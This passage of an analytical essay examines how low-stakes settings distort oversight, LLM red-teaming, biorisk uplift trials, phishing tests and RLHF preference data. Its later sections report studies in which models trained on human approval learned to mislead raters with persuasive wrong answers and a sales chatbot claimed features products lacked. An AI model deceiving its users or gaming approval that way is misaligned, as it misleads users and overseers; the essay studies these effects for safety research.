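Feedback appears to have helped participants fix silent defects. After the first three tasks, they saw how their solutions had done, and the share of these defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defects more often. One had begun to suspect "a trap in the questions". That suspicion is useful in an experiment where a third of the tasks contain a hidden defect, but it might not last through months of work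 with an agent that is usually right.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive.

### Responsibility for a crash that harms nobody

Testers might also take less care because they don't feel responsible for the outcome of a test. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured perceived responsibility in a simulation. They showed 274 people ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into difficulties, such as bad weather. Each time, participants saw six actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the participant's group, an AI system had left six, four, two or one of the actions available. In the last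 video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with more, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible they felt. So even when a crash is invented, how responsible people feel can depend on how much choice they had.

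The experiment does not show that responsibility feels the same in a simulation as in reality, because it included no real drone for comparison. Faas and colleagues list the lack of real consequences as a limitation. It is also easy to accept responsibility for a crash on a screen when nobody will ask for an apology or compensation. The researchers did not test whether people who felt more responsible would check more carefully.

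A permission prompt resembles the version with one available action, because the agent proposes a single command and the developer can only accept or refuse it. Participants in the drone study rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. We can infer little about developers from this, because rejecting everything could not save the drone, while refusing a command can save a database. But if a prompt makes developers feel they have no real choice, it could weaken their sense of responsibility as much on a live system as in a test, and making the test more realistic would not solve the problem.

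### A robot in a smoke-filled corridor

None of these studies shows how the same kind of decision changes between an artificial setting and one that feels real. Before coding agents became common, roboticists compared how people behaved in virtual emergencies and in a staged one, and were surprised by the results.

*Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) describes virtual experiments in which people steered through a maze on a computer and could choose to follow a guide robot. They then made the same choice for a second maze. Some could earn a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. Others had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they found the exit in time. After the robot had guided them badly once, people's willingness to follow it fell by 50% in the imagined emergency and by 30% with the bonus. The bonus may have had less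 effect because it was too small to matter much.

In a later virtual experiment, the robot led participants through an office building to a meeting room, sometimes by a needlessly long route, and then an emergency began. Again, far fewer people followed the robot if it had already performed badly.

Robinette and colleagues recreated this scene in a real building for *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They asked 42 volunteers, most of them students, to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, it led some volunteers into the wrong room first and circled there twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers read an article behind a closed door, the researchers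 filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

Of the 29 volunteers who had already seen the robot fail, 27 followed it or stayed beside it in the emergency, although the researchers had expected people to ignore it. All 13 volunteers who had not seen it fail also followed it. Volunteers questioned its directions only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

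In this case, people looked more careful in the less realistic test than in the staged fire. But the danger may not explain the difference. The smoke was harmless, and Wagner and colleagues report that some volunteers treated it as part of the experiment or felt no immediate danger. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* adds that some may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment.

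A physical robot may also have more influence than one on a screen. Wagner and colleagues cite an experiment in which people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video. In another study they describe, conducted outside the laboratory, a robot asked people to let it into a locked student residence. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway. They may have thought a bomb very unlikely, but they did not know they were in an experiment.

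Later work has made the contrast between virtual and staged emergencies less clear. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, writes that physical experiments designed to check the simulations have produced "mixed results". He also describes a newer virtual experiment in which either one robot led people all the way to the exit or several robots stationed along the route directed them onwards.

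| Share who followed, virtual emergency | Robot led the way | Robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd ran the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd ran the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

Virtual participants do not always abandon a faulty robot. Most followed one even after it made a mistake when it led the way and no crowd contradicted it. But the robot in the staged fire stood and pointed, which is closer to the second column. By that comparison the gap is still very wide, with 19% following the robot in the virtual emergency and 27 of 29 people following or staying with the robot in the smoke-filled building. The direction of the gap may also depend on what the robot says. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty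 and colleagues (2020) found that people in a simulation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of a crowd if the robot explained its directions.

Researchers have not settled the matter with more staged fires, because these are hard to run. Volunteers might panic and hurt themselves, ethics boards limit what researchers may do, and word soon spreads on a university campus that the emergency is fake. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an attempt at a compromise, in which participants experience the emergency in virtual reality. Wagner hopes to use such simulations to find the most promising questions and then test those few in real buildings. He argues that the real-world tests are necessary because the fight-or-flight response, which strongly affects people's decisions, starts only when they believe they may be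 in danger.

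## What can red-teaming in a sandbox show about real misuse?

The staged fire tested only the volunteers' behaviour, because the researchers controlled the robot and the smoke. In red-teaming, the setting may affect the behaviour of both the person who attacks the system and the person who judges the result or tries to stop the attack. In a sandbox, neither faces the consequences they would face outside it.

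### Attackers with permission

The harm from misuse depends on how many people attempt it, how likely they are to succeed and how bad the results are. A red-team exercise cannot measure how many people would attempt it, because the organisers hire people to attack. Outside, someone tempted to misuse a chatbot may have to break the law or do something they know is wrong, and most people who could do it never try. Permission therefore makes a test overstate how common attacks would be. (People in the electric shock experiments were less willing to do harm when they only imagined it, but they were describing themselves, whereas a red-teamer plays somebody else.)

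Pay and short deadlines can make a test understate the danger. A real attacker wants a particular result and may keep trying for months, while a paid tester can stop when the session ends. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of success on each day of trying. A tester with two days will succeed about 10% of the time, but someone with 60 days will succeed about 95% of the time. This assumes the daily chance stays at 5% after repeated failures, which overstates the danger if the attacker lacks the skill to succeed.

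Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, describe in unusual detail the people who did early red-teaming. Anthropic recruited 324 crowd workers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on its chat models. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, or at least $15 an hour. Paying by the conversation rewards quantity, and some workers reused one template, changing only a word or two each time. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. The workers said they enjoyed the task and felt they were helping to make AI less harmful, so their motives were very different from a criminal's.

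The instructions encouraged workers to choose topics within their tolerance for risk. In a sample of the attacks, discrimination and hate speech were among the most common topics, while terrorism and child abuse were among the rarer ones. These frequencies may reflect only what paid workers were willing to write about. Ganguli and colleagues saw no attacks that tested the models' ability to write harmful code, and Anthropic staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

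Permission also doesn't protect red-teamers from what they have to read and write. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of this work. Red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described mental exhaustion, and some felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress. One said that managers had moved the testing of pornographic content from men to women, saying it could harm the men's health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) adds that many red-teamers have insecure jobs, and recommends that they deliberately step out of the attacker's role after each session. A tester who dreads a subject may well explore it less thoroughly than an attacker who is drawn to it, though none of these papers measured that.

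Employers also influence what red-teamers look for. One person interviewed for *Organization Matters* said that companies trying to catch up with competitors see security as "simply about avoiding mistakes and ensuring user traffic". Red-teamers at such a company might focus on embarrassing answers and neglect dangerous ones.

### Disagreement over what counts as harm

An attack in a sandbox has no real victim, so someone has to judge whether it succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful" and instead asked each worker to rate, from 0 to 4, how successfully they had made the AI say something bad. By this measure, about 35% of attacks succeeded. Three reviewers then rated a sample of 1,000 attacks on the same scale.

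The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Kappa was 0.32 for the attacker and reviewers together. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker as well raised it to 0.55. If raters call 35% of attacks successful, a kappa of 0.49 means two raters will disagree on roughly 23% of attacks.

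Some of this disagreement may come from different thresholds, since one reviewer may object to a rude joke that another lets pass. Missing knowledge probably explains some of it too. Ganguli and colleagues point out that a worker who knows nothing about explosives cannot tell whether bomb instructions would work. Such a reviewer may mark an answer as harmful because of its subject, even if the instructions would fail.

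The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how hard it is to get round the safeguards of leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it. A test that counts compliant answers can therefore overstate the danger, even when the raters agree perfectly.

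### Employees who don't know it is a test

Security departments have long tested their own staff with fake phishing emails. The consequences are simulated, but an employee who doesn't suspect a test believes they could be real. These tests therefore avoid one weakness of a sandbox, where people know that nothing is at risk.

For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that 56% of them clicked on at least one malicious link and more than a quarter failed at least twice. Training helped very little, reducing failures by 1.7% according to Witts's *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

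If everyone received all ten emails and had the same 8% chance of clicking on each, about 56% would click at least once, so the 56% does not mean that more than half of employees fall for a typical phishing email. But at that rate only about 18% would fail twice or more, so the real failures must have been concentrated among people who were easier to fool. One person reportedly fell for every email.

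Phishing tests can also keep the base rate of phishing low. The organisation was UC San Diego Health, which has about 23,000 employees. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the organisation receives 30 million emails a month and that its filter blocks half of them, and estimates that about 15,000 malicious ones could get through. That would be about 1 in every 1,000 delivered emails, or fewer than one a month per employee. Ten fake emails in eight months could have tripled the number of phishing emails employees saw, but phishing would still have made up only about 3 in every 1,000 of their messages.

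The click rate in a phishing test is a poor estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The security department can raise or lower the click rate by changing how convincing the fake emails are. Clicking a link is also less serious than handing over a password. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) therefore counted dangerous actions separately from clicks in a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company.

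That experiment also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. Lain and colleagues found that employees kept using it throughout, and that their reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly without overloading the company. So an organisation can detect an attack even if most of its members miss it. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 5% chance of reporting an email, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. Reports from many people can't help when an email goes to only one person, or when a single developer approves an agent's command.

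Researchers sometimes remove this collective defence to measure each person's judgment more accurately. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), a year-long study with more than 13,000 fake emails, divided participants into 30 groups partly to stop colleagues from warning one another. The results probably understate how well the organisation would cope with a real attack, because colleagues' warnings would help.

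Training seemed to help more when it focused on attention rather than rules. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which Jensen and colleagues taught some participants extra rules for spotting phishing and trained others in mindfulness. Ten days later, a fake email asked for their university passwords. Those trained in mindfulness were less likely to fall for it than those who had learned the rules or had no training. Knowing the rules may matter less than stopping to apply them, as with the practitioners in Bihar who knew about rehydration salts but seldom gave them.

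### Announced and unannounced exercises

Organisations also run larger exercises in which a red team tries to break in and security staff try to detect it. Managers may announce the exercise in advance or tell only the few who need to know. An announcement makes defenders pay more attention, which can improve their sensitivity. It also leads them to expect an attack, which lowers the threshold at which they should raise the alarm.

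The second effect can be large even if nobody looks any harder. Suppose 1 suspicious-looking event in 1,000 is normally an attack, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the security staff have a d' of 1.5, like the developer in the worked example, their best policy catches about 22% of attacks and raises false alarms on about 1% of harmless events. If an announcement leads them to expect an attack in 1 event in 100, the best policy catches 78% of attacks and raises false alarms on 23% of harmless events.

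The planted mammograms provide some support for this from another profession, since radiologists missed fewer cancers in the announced laboratory session than in routine work. Anthropic's testers fall between these two conditions, because they knew about the evaluation but not its purpose.

An announced exercise can still show whether defenders are able to detect an attack when they are fully prepared. If they miss it after a week's notice, they would probably miss it without warning too, but catching it is little evidence that they would catch a surprise attack. An unannounced exercise is better evidence of that, but it has to remain secret. Staff who suspect a drill may watch more closely, or they may hesitate to shut down an important service for what they think is an exercise.

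### Novices, written plans and laboratory work

In research on whether AI could help people misuse biology, the conclusions depend heavily on what the judges can observe. Companies worry that a chatbot could give an untrained person enough help to make a dangerous virus. Asking participants to make one would be too dangerous, so researchers either judge what they write or watch them do related work with harmless materials.

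Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had a version of the company's AI with its safeguards removed. Each group had 8 to 10 contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with the newest models scored much higher and had substantially fewer critical failures. UK AISI likewise found that non-experts with AI were much more likely to write a feasible laboratory procedure.

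Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Most of the participants who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good results. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to think the participants did not cheat, but it also gave them little reason to try hard. Even so, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. The AI models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices did not make full use of the help available.

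Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, observed 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, participants worked without guidance, using harmless substitutes, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI as well as the internet. Assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

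| Study | What the researchers judged | People | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 trials | Written plans | 8–10 in each group | Much higher scores |
| UK AISI | Written laboratory procedures | Non-experts | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible procedure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to biology problems | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate |
| Anthropic, 2024 pilot | Basic laboratory work | 8 | No sign of a benefit |
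| Hong and colleagues | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 153 | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% |

Only nine people finished the core tasks in the large laboratory trial, four with AI and five without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It would very probably have detected a 4.7-fold increase, which is how much AI raised the odds of writing a feasible procedure.

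The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. The pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Some of those who got further might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

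*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) shows that a lack of practical skill is at best part of the reason why AI that helps people write about laboratory work may not help them do it. In one task, the original records suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials, yet only 12 succeeded, which made poor technique look like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had made choices that could have worked, so the success rate among them was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original records implied.

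The AI models had often given wrong advice, and the novices, like any overseer who cannot check an answer, did not know enough to notice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse.

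Even a laboratory trial differs from real misuse in ways that could make its results too high or too low. Hong's participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, and the models' safety filters were switched off, all of which made success easier. But participants could not ask other people for help or study in the evenings. In reflections published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors notes that many participants may have been slow to learn to use AI well. Outsiders may also take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, and a trial of that model will usually be over by then.

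Experts overestimated the danger. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people what percentage of novices would finish the core tasks. For novices with AI, the median forecast was 27%, but only 5.2% finished. The 17 virologists predicted 40%, while 30 people chosen for their record of accurate forecasting predicted 16%. The groups were small, but the result is a reason for caution when a red team relies on specialists to judge how dangerous a written answer would be in a novice's hands.

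### Which findings carry over

A weakness that a red team finds in a sandbox generally exists outside it too, if the live system has the same model and safeguards. A criminal who sends the same request can expect much the same response, despite having a different motive. One clear success is enough to show that a weakness exists, and UK AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested. Trials with the safeguards switched off show what a model could help someone do, but not whether the public could get that help.

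Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence than finding one. The 324 crowd workers missed types of attack that Anthropic's staff discovered informally, and a patient attacker might find others that both groups missed.

Comparisons between systems probably carry over to real misuse better than absolute figures do. UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get round the safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A novice would take far longer in both cases, but would probably also find the second model harder.

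Red-teaming in a sandbox can't show how often a weakness causes harm in real use, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If 35% of attacks succeed and 1 conversation in 100,000 is an attack, there will be 3.5 successful attacks per million conversations. If 1 in 1,000 is an attack, there will be 350. The 35% itself depends on whom the company hired and how it paid them, since a worker with a template can record the same weakness fifty times.

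The defenders' catch rate in a sandbox is also a poor estimate of their catch rate against real misuse. It is probably too high when the exercise is announced, because the staff are expecting an attack, but it may be too low when they see nothing in the sandbox worth protecting, so no fixed correction will work.

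## What does preference data gathered at low stakes leave out?

When red-teamers find a weakness, someone reads their report and decides what to change. Preference data affects a model more directly because developers train the model on it, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### How people compare answers today

According to Lambert, an AI company usually hires professional raters through a data vendor, agrees on detailed instructions and receives the comparisons in weekly batches. A small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. Anthropic hires workers through such vendors for "preference selection", among other tasks, according to its Claude Opus 4.8 system card, as quoted by ConductAtlas. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to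 the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. They generated about 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each, though some of that work was red-teaming.

Raters who work on Google's chatbots through the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters", according to a Guardian report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). DataAnnotation, a rating platform, advertises $20 an hour for general work and $40 for coding and scientific subjects. These rates may overstate workers' earnings, since training and some other tasks are unpaid. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study in which platform workers in poorer countries were not paid for about 34% of their working hours.

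Companies publish little about how long raters take, and Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. At $20 an hour, a five-minute comparison would earn the rater about $1.67. The rater would usually earn the same for choosing the other answer, unless a quality check exposed the choice as careless.

Raters often judge answers to questions that other people asked. For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), three to five raters judged each pair of answers to prompts taken from collections of chatbot conversations. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries began with set prompts and then wrote their own. They were paid $28 to $90 an hour and told to rely solely on their own opinions. People who write their own prompts know what they wanted to find out, but they may also reward an answer for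 agreeing with them. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

Raters seldom act on the answers they judge, even when they wrote the prompts themselves. For example, someone paid to write prompts may ask about a mortgage without planning to buy a house.

AI models now do part of this rating, but companies have not replaced hired raters. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Lambert also writes that AI-generated preference data works about as well as human data in academic studies, yet leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Companies also collect signals from their users, who may press a thumbs-up or choose between two answers that ChatGPT shows them side by side. Some companies use these choices only to evaluate models, while others train on them.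 Anthropic says the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user feedback.

### What low stakes could do to a comparison

Developers usually convert comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

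P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. An answer that is 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is 2 points ahead wins 88%. Developers train a reward model by adjusting its scores to make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, including that preferences do not depend on who is rating, and notes that real data often violates them.

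An invented example shows what might happen when raters have little at stake. Suppose one answer is correct but dull, with a fluency of 0.3 and a correctness of 1, and another is fluent but wrong, with a fluency of 1 and a correctness of 0. A rater multiplies each quality by a weight and adds the results. Raters who would have to act on the answer give fluency a weight of 1 and correctness a weight of 2. The correct answer then scores 2.3 against 1 for the fluent one, and wins 79% of comparisons. The table shows how that result might change.

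| | Score of correct answer | Score of fluent answer | Correct answer wins | Wins a majority of 7 raters | Wins a majority of 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 1 and 2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 79% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Same weights, every score 1 point higher | 3.3 | 2.0 | 79% | 96% | Over 99.9% |
| Same weights, half as much care | 1.15 | 0.5 | 66% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| Weights of 1 and 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 43% | 34% | 7% |

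The second row describes raters who become more lenient about everything because nothing depends on their choice. This leniency cancels out because it raises both scores equally, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that only the difference between the scores affects the result. Comparisons have an advantage over approvals here, because a lenient rater must still choose one of the two answers, while a lenient developer lets more faulty commands through. But a comparison cannot show that both answers are dangerous. *HelpSteer3-Preference* let raters say that neither answer was valid, but removed any sample where a rater did so.

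Raters with little at stake may also take less care, as in the third row. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) represent this by multiplying the difference in scores by a number between 0 and 1 for the rater's commitment. At 1, the rater follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and at 0, the rater chooses at random. In between, the choices are noisier and the margin is smaller, but raters still pick the better answer more often than not. A developer can compensate by hiring more raters. In the example, about 27 raters taking half as much care would be as reliable as seven taking full care.

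The last row is more worrying because these raters read both answers as closely as the first group did but care less about correctness, so they prefer the fluent answer. In this example, the ranking reverses once the weight on correctness falls below 0.7. Hiring more raters makes the result worse, because a larger group is more likely to agree on the wrong answer. The reversal resembles the interaction Fitzgerald describes in experiments on hypothetical choices, since low stakes change the ranking only if they affect the two answers differently.

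Noise can still do damage in practice, because developers train reward models on a limited number of comparisons. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models after randomly reversing some of the raters' choices. Reversing about a sixth of the choices halved the average margin for a smaller model, and reversing about a third halved it for a larger one. Developers might not notice, because the usual test, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the choices. Errors on close calls were especially harmful. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. If tired or indifferent raters make most of their mistakes on close calls, which seems likely, their errors will do more harm than the overall error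 rate suggests.

A change in the weight raters give to each quality would be even harder to detect. Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training, which were made by the same kind of rater. If all the raters undervalue correctness, the reward model will predict their choices well and pass the test. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about raters under emotional strain, and adds that AI raters could pass such a bias from one model to the next with no person involved.

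### Do raters favour the wrong qualities?

The example shows that low stakes could reverse raters' preferences, but its weights are invented. There is good evidence that raters sometimes reward qualities other than the ones developers want. Lambert lists several known biases, including a liking for long answers, particular formats, and answers that agree with or flatter the user. The opening words of an answer can also have too much influence. Developers can detect and correct for length fairly easily, but flattery is harder to deal with because it seldom appears in the criteria they give raters.

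Raters may also hold their preferences weakly. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers and then explain their choice. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as "specific and accurate", although it said Lucifer was itself a planet.

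In earlier experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps. They may have noticed more because they cared more about the subject, which would suggest that stakes matter. But those experiments used different materials, and people may remember their own political opinions better than two paragraphs they have just read. Some of Wu's participants may also have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, since 40% showed some awareness of it. Failing to notice a swap also does not show that the original choice was wrong.

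In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions to argue that raters often have no settled preference to report. People asked an unfamiliar question about values construct an answer from whatever considerations come to mind. The researchers analyzed two preference datasets and found that excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Part of that change may reflect the excluded raters' views rather than their inconsistency.

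If raters construct preferences on the spot, stakes could matter a great deal because they affect what comes to mind. A patient with a rash thinks about the consequences of a wrong answer, which a rater reading about the rash may not do. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) models this kind of process mathematically. In its model, people compare two items only on the features that stand out in that pair, so their choices can contradict their true ranking. But Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons are straightforward. When one answer is clearly better, raters probably have a stable preference that low stakes are unlikely to reverse.

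Raters who have little time may approve whatever sounds convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly solved programming problems or answered questions about long texts. After RLHF, the models were no better at either task, but they were more persuasive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

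For the reading questions, the researchers based the training reward on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare the answers of two AI models. Most visitors probably have little at stake, so they may have given correctness too little weight. But the result would look roughly the same if they had given it plenty of weight and could not recognise it. The models are now old, and current ones make far fewer mistakes on such tasks. Still, rewarding approval encourages whatever wins approval, and raters may find a more capable model's errors harder to spot.

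### Preferred answers and useful ones

Some studies have tested whether the answers people prefer are also the ones that help them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve maths and trivia questions using AI-written plans. Each of the 300 questions came with two plans. Participants first said which plan they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They could use a calculator for the maths and a search tool for the trivia.

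The preferred plan was also the more helpful one for 52% of the maths questions and 55.7% of the trivia questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People were about as fast and accurate with the plans they had preferred as with those they had rejected. In one problem, participants had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game. Most preferred a plan that began by adding up her points for the whole season, but only 30% of those who used it got the answer right. Everyone who used the other plan, which worked game by game, got it right.

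These figures probably understate the link between preference and success. On average, only about seven people tried each plan, so the researchers must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful of the two plans, which pushes the agreement towards 50%. Even so, preference was clearly a poor guide to success.

It is much less clear that low stakes were to blame. Participants knew they would have to solve each question, and the 12 fastest and most accurate earned an extra $50, so they had more reason to care than a hired rater usually does. Many could not foresee which plan would work. In one trivia question, a plan's flaw appeared only when the search tool returned an irrelevant page. Someone who only reads the plans would not see such a flaw even if the stakes were higher, though higher stakes might lead a person to try both plans.

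Participants preferred plans with fewer steps, whereas raters in other studies tend to prefer longer answers. AI raters judging the same trivia plans preferred more steps. Perhaps people value brevity more when they have to carry out a plan than when they only have to rate it. That would be an example of stakes changing how much weight people give to brevity, but Balepur and colleagues did not test this explanation.

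In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how learning the outcome affects people's ratings. In an online simulation, 200 people shopped for an item with a set requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Participants questioned a chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

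| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings given after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have judged the two chatbots about equally good. The first chatbot had learned to make unsuitable products sound suitable, for instance by claiming a resolution that a television did not have.

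Participants had more information when they gave the second rating than when they gave the first, but no more at stake, because nobody in this experiment bought a television. Much of what a quick rating leaves out may therefore be knowledge of how things turned out, which higher stakes would not provide. The comparison between the chatbots also provides little evidence about how human raters affect training, because Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots on ratings from an AI model that played the customer.

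A preference may also not predict what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide £97 between themselves and a charity, knowing that the researchers would carry out their decision if they won a lottery. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. This doesn't necessarily mean the advice failed, since participants may have already known what they wanted to do.

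### Nobody seems to have varied the raters' stakes

To test directly whether low stakes reverse raters' preferences, researchers could give two groups of raters the same pairs of answers, make more depend on one group's choices, and see whether the groups preferred different answers. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the claim is a reasonable hypothesis without direct evidence for or against it.

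Several experiments come close to testing whether payment changes how people compare answers. Marcoccia and colleagues varied payment, but their participants answered factual questions with AI advice instead of comparing two answers. Liu and colleagues paid for careful comparisons, but offered the money to everyone. They asked 90 people to choose the safer of two answers in nine pairs and paid a bonus, worth half the basic fee, to those who got two hidden test questions right. Among the half of participants whose test questions looked like all the others, those who passed agreed with the established answers on the remaining pairs 92% of the time, compared with 81% for those who failed. The test questions distinguished careful raters from careless ones, but without a group that was offered no bonus, the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

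Test questions of this kind, which companies call golden questions, are also poorly suited to detecting a change in how raters weigh different qualities. Most comparisons have no true answer to check a rater against, as *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend using pairs with an obvious answer, and they chose the pairs that an existing reward model was most certain about. A rater who reads attentively but cares too little about correctness will probably pass, because the better answer in an obvious pair tends to be better on every quality. If earlier raters undervalued correctness, the reward model may have learned to do the same, so new raters could pass by agreeing with the old ones.

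Researchers have sometimes avoided real stakes for practical reasons. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), raters said how much they would pay for an answer but never paid anything, because selling individual answers to raters is difficult to arrange. The paper defends this by citing evidence that real and hypothetical payments are not very different, which is an optimistic reading of the research on hypothetical bias. Still, if raters overstated every amount in the same proportion, their ranking of the answers would not change.

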